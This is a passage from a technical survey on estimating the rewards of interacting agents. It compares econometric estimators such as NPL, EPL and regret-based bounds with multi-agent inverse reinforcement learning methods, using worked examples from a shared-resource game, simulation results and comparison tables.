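Dearing and Blevins prove convergence only for starting points near the maximum likelihood estimate. With several equilibria, a poor start could lead to the wrong one. When no consistent estimate is available to start from, they recommend running EPL from several starting points and keeping the converged result with the highest likelihood. This worked well in their simulations with random starts.

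### Simulations with five agents

The larger test uses Aguirregabiria and Mira's five-firm game with an entry cost of 1, in samples of 1,600 and 6,400 markets. It stops both algorithms after 100 rounds.

When the effect of rivals was 1, both NPL and EPL did well and usually converged in four or five rounds. When it was 4, NPL did not converge in any data set. With 6,400 markets, its final estimates averaged 2.62 for the effect of rivals and 1.22 for the entry cost. EPL's estimates averaged 4.00 and 1.00, and it always converged, in a median of five rounds.

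In the intermediate case, where the true effect of rivals is 2.5, NPL looks more accurate than it is. It failed to converge in 69% of the larger samples, yet its mean squared error for this effect was 0.048, compared with 0.088 for EPL. Dearing and Blevins attribute the low error to NPL's estimates clustering near 2.4, which is roughly the largest effect at which the algorithm is stable and happens to be close to the true value. When the true effect is 4, the estimates cluster in nearly the same place and are badly wrong.

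Most of EPL's benefit comes from the first round. With an effect of 4 and 1,600 markets, the two-step estimate had a mean squared error of 0.60. One round of EPL reduced it to 0.13 and three rounds to 0.09. Further rounds made almost no difference.

Dearing and Blevins also estimated competition between Costco, Sam's Club and BJ's in 1,600 US counties. NPL and EPL gave very similar estimates because the estimated competition was weak. The NPL estimate alone would not have justified concluding that competition was weak, since NPL also understates strong competition. An analyst with the computing resources to run EPL should do so even if NPL converges and implies a low spectral radius.

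### What a round of EPL costs

EPL takes longer per round than NPL because it solves for all the agents' values together. The five-firm game has 160 states, two actions per firm and eight reward parameters. In each round, NPL solves nine linear systems per firm, 45 in total, each with 160 equations. EPL solves nine systems, but each has 5 × 160 × 2 = 1,600 equations. By the worst-case operation count, an EPL round would take 200 times as long as an NPL round.

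The measured difference is much smaller, partly because most entries in such systems are usually zero. An EPL round took 4 to 8 times as long as an NPL round in the five-firm game and about the same time in the two-firm game. The ratio for minimum distance was 12 to 26, even though Bugni and Bunting's game is much smaller.

The total time also depends on the number of rounds. When the effect of rivals was 4 and there were 6,400 markets, EPL took 0.6 seconds per data set on average and NPL took 3.3, because NPL always ran to the limit of 100 rounds. When the effect was 1, NPL was faster overall.

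The systems can get too large in games with many agents. A game with ten firms, two actions and five market sizes has 5,120 states and 102,400 values, and the full matrix of the values' derivatives would take up about 84 gigabytes. Dearing and Blevins suggest using iterative solvers for these games but have not tested EPL on any this large.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

Another way to avoid the best-response update is to search over the rewards and the equilibrium at the same time. Su and Judd proposed this for structural models in 2012, and Egesdal, Lai and Su extended it to dynamic games in 2015. The analyst gives an optimiser the problem

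maximise Σ log Pᵢ(aᵢₜ | xₜ) over θ and P, subject to P = Ψ(θ, P).

The equilibrium condition has to hold only at the solution, so the optimiser can try pairs of θ and P that are not equilibria, and the analyst never has to solve the game at a trial θ. The equilibrium does not have to be stable under best responses, and the global maximum is the maximum likelihood estimate.

That maximum is hard to find. In the five-firm game, the optimiser must choose 8 reward parameters and 800 probabilities, subject to 800 nonlinear constraints. The problem is not concave, and most published applications use a commercial solver. Dearing and Blevins acknowledge that the approach is feasible and performs well in Egesdal, Lai and Su's work, but argue that a few rounds of linear systems and logits may be easier to compute.

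With the shared-resource log, the optimiser can stop in the wrong place. On the line of equilibria at θ = −1, the best-fitting pair is (0.51, 0.49), with a log-likelihood of −1.39 per period. No small change that respects the constraints improves the fit, so the optimiser can stop there and report half the true penalty. The global maximum, at θ = −2.03, has a log-likelihood of −1.27 per period. An analyst can find the mistake by running the optimiser from several starting values and comparing the likelihoods.

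### Linearising the constraint in other models

EPL's simple logit step requires rewards that are linear in θ. *Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints* (Fukasawa, 2026) removes this requirement. Each round of its Sequential Linearly Constrained (SLC) algorithm keeps the original likelihood but replaces the equilibrium condition with a linear approximation around the current estimate. When the equilibrium condition is linear in θ, SLC is the same as EPL.

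The algorithm also works with moment conditions instead of a likelihood. Fukasawa proves that it converges at a nearly quadratic rate in large samples, which means that each round roughly squares the remaining error once the estimate is close to the solution. The analyst doesn't need a consistent first estimate of the agents' behaviour, but the starting point must be near the solution. Under further conditions, a line search, which shortens any step that fails to make progress, can extend convergence to starting points farther away.

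For large games, SLC's most useful feature may be that it does not have to compute or store the matrix of derivatives. An iterative solver needs only that matrix's product with a given list of numbers, which the analyst can approximate by changing the values slightly and evaluating the equilibrium condition again. Fukasawa tests SLC on a dynamic game with hidden variables that change over time and on a model of consumer demand, and reports that it can be several times faster than solving the model at every trial θ. He does not claim that SLC is always faster, since some standard cases already have good shortcuts for solving the model.

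SLC and EPL also make standard errors easier to compute. The usual maximum likelihood formula applies because first-step errors have no first-order effect on the final estimates. NPL in games needs a more complicated formula or repeated estimation on resampled data.

### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mainly on whether the analyst can solve the linear systems for all agents together. In the table, "few" agents means few enough for this to be practical, as with five firms and 160 states. The spectral radius is measured at a smoothed two-step estimate. The recommendations assume that the log comes from one equilibrium and that the data identify θ.

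| Number of agents | First step | Measured spectral radius | Recommended estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any | Near zero | NPL, iterated to convergence |
| Any | Exact probabilities read from the agents' networks | Not needed | Log-odds regression, without iterating |
| Few | Smoothed and close to the observed frequencies | Any | EPL, for at least three rounds |
| Few | Poor | Unreliable | EPL or constrained maximum likelihood from many starts, keeping the highest likelihood |
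| Many | Smoothed and close to the observed frequencies | Well below one in nearly all resamples | NPL |
| Many | Smoothed and close to the observed frequencies | Near or above one | Spectral NPL from several starts, or SLC without stored derivatives, checked against the two-step estimate |
| Many | Poor | Unreliable | Two-step estimate with moment conditions, treated as provisional until there are more records |

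Aguirregabiria and Mira provide a version of NPL that allows for hidden types, meaning lasting unobserved differences between markets. Dearing and Blevins leave such a version of EPL to future work. An analyst who needs hidden types can use NPL if the equilibrium appears stable, and otherwise has to find an observed variable that stands in for the hidden type.

### Problems that a better algorithm does not solve

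All these estimators assume that every record in the log comes from the same equilibrium. If half the records come from (1, 0) and half from (0, 1), maximum likelihood gives −1, the same wrong value as the two-step estimate, so the analyst has to separate the records by equilibrium before estimating.

Unidentified rewards cause a similar failure. Suppose the analyst also estimates α, the extra reward for using the resource. Even unlimited data from the symmetric equilibrium would then determine only α + θ/3. In the 100-period log, however, the agents' frequencies are 0.34 and 0.32, and the two best-response equations have a unique solution, θ = −1 and α = −0.34. These values reproduce both frequencies exactly, so no maximum-likelihood estimator can find a better fit.

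That solution comes entirely from sampling noise. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's gives P₁ − P₂ = −θ(P₁ − P₂), so θ is −1 whenever the two frequencies differ. Another log from the same agents would give the same θ, as would a log from agents with a different penalty playing their own symmetric equilibrium.

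## Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning: what carries over

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own methods for inferring the rewards of interacting agents, and have tested them on drivers, simulated robots, hotel chains and mice. Most of these methods closely resemble an econometric estimator, and an analyst who recognises which one can often predict how the method will fail.

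### Methods based on deviations

Bajari, Benkard and Levin's estimator uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) build an IRL method on the same comparison between keeping a policy and deviating from it. An agent's regret is the gain it could have had by deviating.

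The equilibrium concept is correlated equilibrium, in which a signal such as a traffic light may coordinate the agents and no agent gains by ignoring it. The logged behaviour only has to be close to such an equilibrium. Rewards are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with the same unknown weights for every agent. For each deviation, such as switching from one road to another, the analyst calculates from the log how much each feature would have changed on average. Whatever the weights, the largest regret (the most an agent could gain by deviating) must be no greater in the predicted behaviour than in the log. For example, if the logged drivers could have saved at most two minutes by switching, the predicted drivers must not be able to save more.

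Many predictions meet this requirement, so Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. In that prediction, a joint action is less likely the more regret it would cause. The weights on the different regrets also give an estimate of the reward weights.

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home. The game has 16,384 joint actions but only 84 possible switches from one route to another, so a short log contains a lot of information about regret. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each joint action occurred became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations. They then changed the game by adding a road, adding a driver, making fuel more important or slowing the main road. On the changed games, the method's log loss, a measure of prediction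 error, was between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic regression that ignored strategy. The true behaviour would have scored about 2.7 and random choice about 6.8.

In an extended version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) used an econometrician's data on six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties. Each quarter, a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing. Compared with a model that used no features, the regret method reduced log loss by 6.3%, single-agent IRL by 4.3% and logistic regression by 2.6%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the gain came entirely from predicting which one. These experiments tested only predictions, so they do not show that the recovered reward weights are correct.

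Assuming correlated equilibrium also makes pooling less harmful. If no agent can gain by deviating in either of two groups of records, none can gain on average across both, so a mixture of equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. For a pool of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the shared-resource game, the correlated-equilibrium conditions give the correct bound, θ ≤ −1, whereas the two-step method estimates θ as exactly −1.

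Goktas and colleagues use Nash equilibrium and hold the observed policies fixed. For each value of the reward parameters θ, one optimiser finds each agent's most profitable deviation, so the analyst does not have to choose which deviations to test. Another optimiser estimates θ by minimising the total gain from these deviations.

In the 100-period shared-resource log, agent 1 uses the resource when its draw exceeds 0.66, while its best threshold is −0.32θ. A threshold that is off by d lowers the agent's payoff by d²/2 on average. The total gain from deviating is therefore half the sum of (0.66 + 0.32θ)² and (0.68 + 0.34θ)², which is smallest at θ = −2.03. Minimizing this gain is identical to the two-step least-squares regression in this game, so it gives the same answer.

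Goktas and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a solution in polynomial time when each agent's regret is a convex function of θ. If the analyst has only histories of play, the algorithm searches for θ and an equilibrium together, much like constrained maximum likelihood. They note that this equilibrium need not be the one that produced the data. Their method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard time-series model, but good forecasts are only indirect evidence about the rewards.

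### Linear equations from the observed policies

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study two-player zero-sum games with an entropy bonus. Both players follow softmax policies that are best responses to each other, which economists call a logit or quantal response equilibrium. Let μ and ν be the two policies, let σ be the entropy weight, and let player 1's payoff be φ(a, b)·θ for known features φ. Taking the log of the ratio of two of player 1's action probabilities gives

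Σ ν(b) [φ(a, b) − φ(1, b)]·θ = σ log [μ(a) / μ(1)],

summed over player 2's actions b. Player 2 has similar equations with the sign reversed. With m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations, all linear in θ. Liao and colleagues estimate both policies from the log, insert them into the equations and solve for θ by least squares. This is the log-odds regression from the two-step estimator, applied to a one-shot game. They extend it to games with several states by also estimating the transition probabilities.

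Liao and colleagues prove that the data identify θ exactly when there are as many independent equations as θ has entries. Matching pennies fails this condition. Player 1 wins θ if the two coins match and nothing otherwise, and player 2 loses the same amount. Both players choose heads half the time whatever θ is, so every equation becomes 0 = 0. When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues construct a confidence set for all the values of θ that fit.

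Ordinary least squares gives equations with rare actions the same weight as the others, although their log probabilities are estimated less precisely. With 1,000 periods of data, the standard error of an estimated log probability is about 0.03 if the true probability is 0.5 and about 0.31 if it is 0.01. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's optimal weights, from the econometric literature, could improve the estimates by giving the noisier equations less influence.

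Liao and colleagues assume the analyst knows σ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates it together with θ. Behaviour depends only on the ratio θ/σ, so the paper assumes the length of θ is known, for example 1. If least squares gives θ/σ = (3, 4), which has length 5, then assuming θ has length 1 gives σ = 0.2 and θ = (0.6, 0.8). If the true length is 10, the correct values are σ = 2 and θ = (6, 8).

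Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, in a game with 20 actions per player and eight features. The estimated relative importance of the features stayed accurate, while the estimate of σ changed in proportion to the assumed length. When the assumed length is correct, the errors in θ and σ shrink at the usual rate, so four times as much data halves them.

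### Two meanings of pseudo-likelihood

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called MA-AIRL, which also rests on a pseudo-likelihood. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's pseudo-likelihood, an agent responds to the others' choice probabilities. In MA-AIRL's, it responds to the actions that the others took in the same period:

P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, x) is proportional to exp(Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

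Agents can behave this way if they see the others' actions before choosing, or if they learn from a shared signal what the others will do. The matching equilibrium concept, logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, is based on a hypothetical process in which the agents revise their actions in turn, each responding to the others' latest choices. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions, and it is unique for any set of rewards.

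The difference matters when agents choose simultaneously. Suppose two agents choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both follow a softmax with precision 1/σ = 3, so a match is worth 3 in units of σ. In one equilibrium, each agent chooses A with probability 0.93, which gives log-odds of 2.58. Given the other agent's policy, A matches 93% of the time and B 7%, a difference of 0.86. An analyst who conditions on policies correctly infers that a match is worth 2.58/0.86 = 3.

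An analyst who conditions on realised actions sees that the agents match in 87% of periods. The log-odds of matching are 1.89, so the analyst infers that a match is worth 1.89. With that reward, the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game has both agents choosing A half the time, so the estimated model cannot reproduce the behaviour in the log. If the analyst also allows the agents to prefer A for its own sake, the estimated value of matching falls to zero, because the agents choose independently and neither one's action helps to predict the other's.

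MA-AIRL does not maximise this pseudo-likelihood directly. It trains a policy for each agent that depends only on the state, along with a classifier that tries to distinguish logged behaviour from the behaviour of these policies. The classifier gives a joint action a in state x the probability

exp(fᵢ(x, a)) / [exp(fᵢ(x, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | x)]

of coming from the log, where qᵢ is agent i's trained policy and fᵢ is a learned function that serves as its reward. The algorithm alternates between improving the classifier and training the policies on fᵢ.

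If training succeeds completely, the classifier outputs one half everywhere, so fᵢ(x, a) = log qᵢ(aᵢ | x). The learned function is then the logarithm of the agent's own policy and contains no information about how the agents affect one another. In the matching game, f₁ would be −0.07 for A and −2.65 for B, whatever agent 2 did. To avoid this, MA-AIRL splits fᵢ into a reward and a state-dependent shaping term. That can help in games with several states, but a one-shot game has no future value for the shaping term to account for.

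The alternation between rewards and policies resembles the NPL algorithm but carries different risks. Giving each agent a flexible reward function can correct the gap that made NPL drift in the shared-resource game, but it may do so by attributing every difference in behaviour to rewards.

The experiments used simulated agents moving on a plane, with 200 logged episodes of 50 steps. In a task where three agents had to reach three landmarks, MA-AIRL's policies had an average reward of −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the agents in the log, −52.8 for a method that only imitates behaviour, and −391.3 for random actions. In a competitive task, the average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for the imitation method. Rewards in these tasks depend mainly on the agents' positions, which are part of the state, so the tasks do not test whether MA-AIRL can recover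 a reward that depends on other agents' current actions.

### Learning the value of future play

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to conditioning on policies. Each agent has a belief about what the others will do and responds to it with a softmax. The method sets this belief equal to the others' logged behaviour. If every agent responds this way to the others' true policies, the result is a logit equilibrium, but the method never has to solve for one.

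The method learns belief-conditioned successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature after an agent takes an action. These are the regressors Zᵢ of the two-step estimator. Temporal-difference learning estimates them from the log without a transition model, as in Adusumilli and Eckardt's version. A neural network also learns the features themselves. When actions are continuous, the softmax requires an integral over all possible actions, so the method instead learns to score the logged action above sampled alternatives.

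MA-UITD leaves out Eᵢ, the term in the econometric two-step estimator for the value of future shocks or entropy bonuses. In the fishing example, this lowers the estimated reward for fishing a full stock from 0.53 to 0.20 and for fishing a low stock from −1.67 to −2.00. The omission is correct only if the agents ignore this part of their future payoff. Agents trained with an entropy bonus do not ignore it, so an analyst studying them should include the term.

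Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on simulated tasks with two agents. The third method, MAMQL, also averages over the other agents' policies but needs further runs in the environment. The table shows the correlation between the recovered and true rewards when actions were discrete.

| Task | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering two landmarks together | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
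| Keeping an opponent from a landmark | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Reaching a landmark despite an opponent | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Collecting gems alone or together | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

MA-UITD assumes that rewards depend only on the state the agents reach, which suits these tasks. It was less reliable with continuous actions, particularly in competition. The agent it trained to keep an opponent from a landmark earned −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the original agent.

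Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to pairs of mice that had to meet to get a reward. One mouse in each pair tended to lead and the other to follow. The method attributed the leader's behaviour mainly to its own location and the follower's more to being close to its partner. Across five pairs, the inferred weight on closeness was higher for followers than for leaders (p = 0.026). This account is plausible, but the true rewards are unknown. Two mice with identical rewards might also settle into different roles, like the agents in the lopsided equilibria of the shared-resource game. Fitting separate rewards to each mouse cannot rule this out.

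### How the methods match

| Method | Equilibrium concept | Held fixed at the data | Closest econometric estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waugh and colleagues | Approximate correlated equilibrium | Average regret from each deviation | Bajari, Benkard and Levin's inequalities |
| Goktas and colleagues | Nash equilibrium | Observed policies | The same inequalities, with an optimiser choosing the deviations |
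| *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Logistic stochastic best response equilibrium | Logged joint actions | NPL's alternation, with a different pseudo-likelihood |
| Liao and colleagues | Logit equilibrium of a zero-sum game | Both players' policies | Log-odds regression |
| Virk and colleagues | Logit equilibrium of a zero-sum game | Both players' policies | Log-odds regression with an assumed reward scale |
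| Zhang and colleagues | Softmax responses to the others' observed policies | The others' logged behaviour | Two-step estimation with temporal-difference learning |

### Does entropy regularisation leave only one equilibrium?

Freihaut and Ramponi present entropy regularisation as a way to guarantee a unique equilibrium, citing work by Leonardos and co-authors on competitive games. They apply the claim to general-sum games, where it is false without a condition on the type of game or the size of the entropy weight, and they state no such condition.

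The matching game is a counterexample. If agent 2 chooses A with probability p, then A is worth p to agent 1 and B is worth 1 − p. With precision 3, agent 1 chooses A with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−3(2p − 1))].

Agent 2 responds to agent 1 in the same way. Because each agent is more likely to choose A when the other is, both must choose A with the same probability in equilibrium. The formula's output equals its input p at three values, about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93, so the game has three equilibria.

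More randomness can remove the extra equilibria. The response curve is steepest at p = 0.5, where its slope is half the precision. If the precision is 2 or less, the slope never exceeds 1, and the curve crosses the line of equal probabilities only once, at 0.5. At a precision of 2.5, there are two more equilibria, at about 0.14 and 0.86.

The same thing happens in Freihaut and Ramponi's stag-hunt example, with payoffs of 3, 1 and 0. If both hunters have an entropy weight of 0.2, the game has equilibria in which each hunts stag with probability 0.008, 0.17 or almost 1. A game with two agents and two actions has a unique equilibrium if the precision times the interaction effect is below 4. This sufficient condition is the one Blevins and Jeong cite, applied to softmax responses. The interaction effect is how much the payoff advantage of one action changes when the other agent switches actions.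 It is 2 in the matching game and 4 in the stag hunt. The analyst can't meet the condition by adding randomness, because the entropy weight is a property of the agents that produced the log.

In zero-sum games, the equilibrium is unique for any positive entropy weight. One player maximises and the other minimises the same function, and the entropy bonuses ensure that each has exactly one best response to any policy of the other. Suppose (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′) were both equilibria. Equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so (μ′, ν) would also be an equilibrium. Then μ and μ′ would both be best responses to ν, so they are the same policy. The same argument applies to player 2. Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues can therefore rely on uniqueness.

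A unique equilibrium can be unstable. In matching pennies with θ = 1 and precision 3, the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time. At that equilibrium, the derivative matrix of the best responses has eigenvalues of ±1.5i, so its spectral radius is 1.5 and repeated best responses spiral away from the equilibrium. Moving 30% of the way to the best response in each round reduces the radius to 0.83. An analyst who uses an iterative method on a zero-sum game therefore still has to check stability.

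The false claim has little effect on Freihaut and Ramponi's equations for recovering rewards, because these condition on the observed policies. It matters when someone uses the recovered rewards to predict behaviour, since the same rewards may also support an equilibrium that doesn't appear in the log.

### What transfers to IRL

If the agents choose simultaneously and independently, the analyst should condition on their policies. Software logs can also contain sequential decisions. For example, two bidding programs may submit sealed bids at the same moment in one market and respond to visible bids in another. The analyst should model what each program could see when it chose, so a visible earlier bid belongs in the state.

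Checks for pooling also carry over, because they depend on the log and not on how the analyst models rewards. The gem-collecting experiment shows why they are needed. Each agent can collect its own gem for a reward of 1, or both can collect a purple gem together for 6. Half of the logged behaviour came from fully cooperative agents and half from fully competitive ones. MA-UITD fits one set of policies to all of it, so its agents must form a single expectation about partners who behaved in two different ways. Its policies earned 2.95 on average, compared with 3.58 in the log. The recovered rewards had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the true ones, although pooling may not be the only reason. The usual remedy, fitting separate policies with a shared reward function, applies here too.

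The purple gem made up half of the gems collected in the log, compared with 45% of those collected by MA-UITD's trained policies, 51% by MAMQL's and 0% by MA-AIRL's, which converged entirely to competitive play. Comparing the trained policies with the log reveals this failure, as it does for NPL. NPL's disturbance test also works for methods that retrain policies in a loop, with a round of training replacing a round of NPL.

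### What does not transfer yet

Econometric standard errors measure how much an estimate would change with another log from the same agents. The variation reported in the MA-AIRL and MA-UITD experiments is instead across training seeds, with three seeds for MA-UITD. Different seeds can give nearly identical results on the same log even if a new log would change the estimated rewards a lot. Resampling whole episodes and repeating the training would measure the uncertainty from the log, but would require many training runs.

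With learned features, a standard error for a single weight also means little, because the network can double every feature and halve every weight without changing the reward. It makes more sense to report uncertainty about the difference in reward between two specific outcomes. The correlations in these experiments don't measure scale, so a reward of 1.89 for matching correlates perfectly with the true reward of 3, even though the two rewards support different equilibria.

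Convergence theory also generally does not cover neural networks that learn both the features and the rewards, because Goktas and colleagues assume convexity and Virk and colleagues assume rewards that are linear in known features. NPL's spectral-radius condition assumes that each round finds the best θ for the current policies, but MA-AIRL and MA-UITD update their networks by small gradient steps. A disturbance test can still show that a particular run is unstable, but passing it does not show that training will reach the right rewards.

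Large numbers of agents remain hard. Freihaut and Ramponi bound the number of samples that a simple uniform sampling method needs in an entropy-regularised game. Their bound grows in proportion to

(number of states × number of joint actions) / [(1 − β)⁴ ε² Δ⁴],

apart from a few other factors, where ε is the permitted error and Δ is the smallest probability of any action. With two actions each, two agents have 4 joint actions and ten agents have 1,024. Halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16. The bound covers the worst case, and learning from logged joint actions avoids listing every combination, but the log still has to include the interactions that the analyst wants to learn about.

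Single-agent IRL has been applied at a far larger scale than multi-agent IRL. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. The multi-agent experiments with neural networks described here involve only two or three agents. Rawat and Rust think combining temporal-difference learning with two-step estimation is a promising way to connect the two fields, but the accuracy of this approach with many interacting agents is still unknown.

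## When the agents are still learning

Every estimator so far assumes that each agent responds optimally to what the others actually do. A program that is still learning may not yet do this. Its policy can change while the log is being recorded, lag behind changes in the other agents' behaviour, or depend on variables the analyst left out of the state. Copies of one program may also make the same errors at the same time.

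### How learning distorts the rewards

Suppose agent 2 in the shared-resource game previously used the resource 20% of the time and now uses it a third of the time, but agent 1 still acts on the old rate. If the true θ is −2, agent 1 uses the resource with probability 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. An analyst who assumes that agent 1 knows the current rate solves 0.6 = 1 + θ/3 and gets θ = −1.2. If agent 1 instead overestimated the rate at 0.4, it would use the resource 20% of the time, and the analyst would get θ = −2.4.

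Comparing the two agents' estimates may not reveal the error. If agent 2 still believes that agent 1 uses the resource a third of the time, agent 2 also keeps using it a third of the time, and agent 2's equation gives θ = −1.11. In a log of 100 periods, the gap between −1.2 and −1.11 is smaller than its standard error.

A policy that changes during the log causes a different error. Suppose each agent moves 1% of the way towards its best response every period, starting from probabilities of 0.383 and 0.283. The symmetric equilibrium is unstable, so the agents drift apart and reach 0.469 and 0.198 after 100 periods. Their average rates are 0.419 and 0.248, which give θ = −2.34 from agent 1's equation and −1.80 from agent 2's. Agent 1 is raising its use more slowly than a best response would, and the analyst mistakes the delay for a larger penalty. If an agent moves a fraction η of the way each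 period for T periods, the error in agent 1's estimate is

−(total change in P₁) / (ηT × average P₂).

The error is therefore small when the log is long compared with the time the agents take to adjust. This formula holds only where best responses are linear. Where they are nonlinear, averaging over time fails for the same reason that pooling several equilibria does.

Copies of one model can violate the assumption of independent shocks. Suppose two copies learned against independent partners to use the resource when their private draw exceeds 2/3, but in deployment both receive the same draw. They then use the resource together a third of the time and never alone. Their individual frequencies still give θ = −2, but de Paula and Tang's statistic is 1/3 − 1/9 = 0.22, so an analyst who assumed independent shocks would conclude that the agents benefit from acting together. If the copies keep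 learning from their payoffs, they find that using the resource always leads to a collision, and both stop. No value of θ fits that log, because an agent whose partner never uses the resource should always use it.

The estimate can also be wrong when agents remember past play. Two agents that remember who used the resource last can take turns. If the analyst leaves the last period's actions out of the state, the estimate is −1, as it was for the pooled log. Adding those actions to the state removes this error, but agents that remember can also retaliate, so the analyst has to account for the value of future play even though the resource never changes. A network with a long memory may base its actions on far more history than an analyst could tabulate.

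### Bounding the rewards by regret

Many learning algorithms guarantee that, whatever the other agents do, an agent will earn on average over a long run almost as much as it would have earned from the best single action in hindsight. The shortfall is called regret. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) infers rewards from this guarantee alone, without assuming stable policies or correct beliefs.

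They study advertisers who bid for places beside search results and pay for each click. Let v be the unknown value of a click to the advertiser. For every alternative bid b′, small regret requires

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε,

where ΔP and ΔC are the changes in average clicks and average cost if the advertiser had always bid b′, and ε is the regret that the analyst allows. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks for an extra $15, while a lower one would have lost 10 clicks and saved $9. With no regret, a click must be worth between $0.90 and $1.50. A larger ε widens this interval.

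Dropping the equilibrium assumption slows convergence only slightly. Under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at the rate (log N / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of sampled auctions, compared with N^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumes equilibrium.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's Bing that changed their bids up to several times an hour. For each advertisement, they found the value of a click that implied the least regret. In a typical account, this regret was essentially zero for almost 30% of the advertisements. For the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. They interpret this as a sign that the bidders were still learning, although a change in the value of a click during the week could produce the same pattern. Bids averaged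 about 60% of the inferred values, but nobody could check those values against the true ones.

The choice of ε is the weak point. In the outdated-belief example, agent 1 earns 0.020 per period and could earn 0.056 with its best fixed rule, so its regret is 0.036. The θ with the least regret is again −1.2, where regret is zero. Setting ε = 0.01 gives a range from −1.62 to −0.78, which excludes the true value. Setting ε = 0.04 gives a range from −2.05 to −0.35, which includes the true value but is very wide.

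Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, derive ε from the speed at which learning algorithms are guaranteed to reduce regret. They also extend the approach to general games with private information and prove that regret vanishes exactly when average play approaches the set of Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no agent that knows only its own private information would gain by committing to a fixed action instead of following the joint pattern of play. Average play may never settle at one point in this set, so the data generally give bounds on the rewards.

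These bounds need a lot of data. Lomys and Magnolfi simulated two sellers with randomly varying costs, whose programs favoured prices that would have earned more in past periods. The true mean cost was 3 and the standard deviation was 1. With 500,000 periods, the bounds showed only that the standard deviation was below 9.30. With 4 million, they put the mean between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. These bounds allowed for as much regret as the worst-case guarantee permits, but actual regrets averaged about a hundredth of that allowance. An allowance based on simulated regrets gave tight bounds on both parameters with only 100,000 periods. An analyst who has the agents' training code can run the same kind of simulation.

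They then used prices from Swappa, an online marketplace for used phones, to estimate that its largest sellers earn average markups of $21 to $51 per device. This estimate assumes that the sellers' pricing has low regret, which no one can verify from the data without knowing the sellers' costs.

If agents learn poorly, averaging all candidate values of an unknown payoff may work better than choosing the one with the least regret. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) weights each value in this average by exp(−λ × regret), where λ controls how strongly regret counts against a candidate. On experiments with human players, the weighted average was clearly more accurate than the least-regret value.

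Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared quantal regret with four behavioural models, using data from people who played games with two actions per player for 200 periods each. Noti hid one known payoff at a time and tried to recover it with each method. In one of the models, each player responds optimally to a small sample of its opponent's past actions, as a program that stores limited recent experience might. All four models recovered the payoffs better than Nash equilibrium did. They came close to the true payoff more often than quantal regret, but they also made some large errors, so quantal regret had the lower mean squared error. Nobody knows whether this ranking holds for software.

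### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

An outdated belief can last so long that behaviour looks steady. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) show in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* that an exclusion restriction can help here too. A variable that affects only agent 2's reward should affect agent 1's behaviour only through agent 1's belief about agent 2.

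In the shared-resource game, a fee that only agent 2 pays is such a variable. Agent 1 uses the resource with probability 1 + α + θB, where B is its belief about agent 2's rate of use. If its beliefs are correct, plotting its rate against agent 2's actual rate across fee levels gives a straight line. Any two points lie on a line, so the test needs at least three fee levels.

Suppose agent 2 has long faced fees of 0 and 0.2 on different days, and agent 1's beliefs about those days are correct. Agent 2 then faces a new fee of 0.1, but agent 1 behaves as if there were no fee.

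| Agent 2's fee | Agent 2's rate of use | Agent 1's rate of use | Agent 1's rate with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 (new) | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The analyst recovers the reward parameters, α = 0 and θ = −2, from the familiar days. Given these values, agent 1's rate on the new days implies an outdated belief that agent 2 uses the resource 33% of the time, while agent 2 actually uses it 23% of the time.

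This works only if the analyst knows where beliefs are correct. In the working-paper version of their study, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2012) examine competing retail chains and assume that a chain's beliefs are correct for markets close to its rival's existing stores but may be wrong elsewhere. They find significant evidence of biased beliefs. For trained agents, the natural counterpart is to assume correct beliefs in situations that came up often late in training. If the program explicitly predicts the other agents' actions and the analyst can read those predictions, measuring beliefs directly would be safer.

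### Modelling the learning rule

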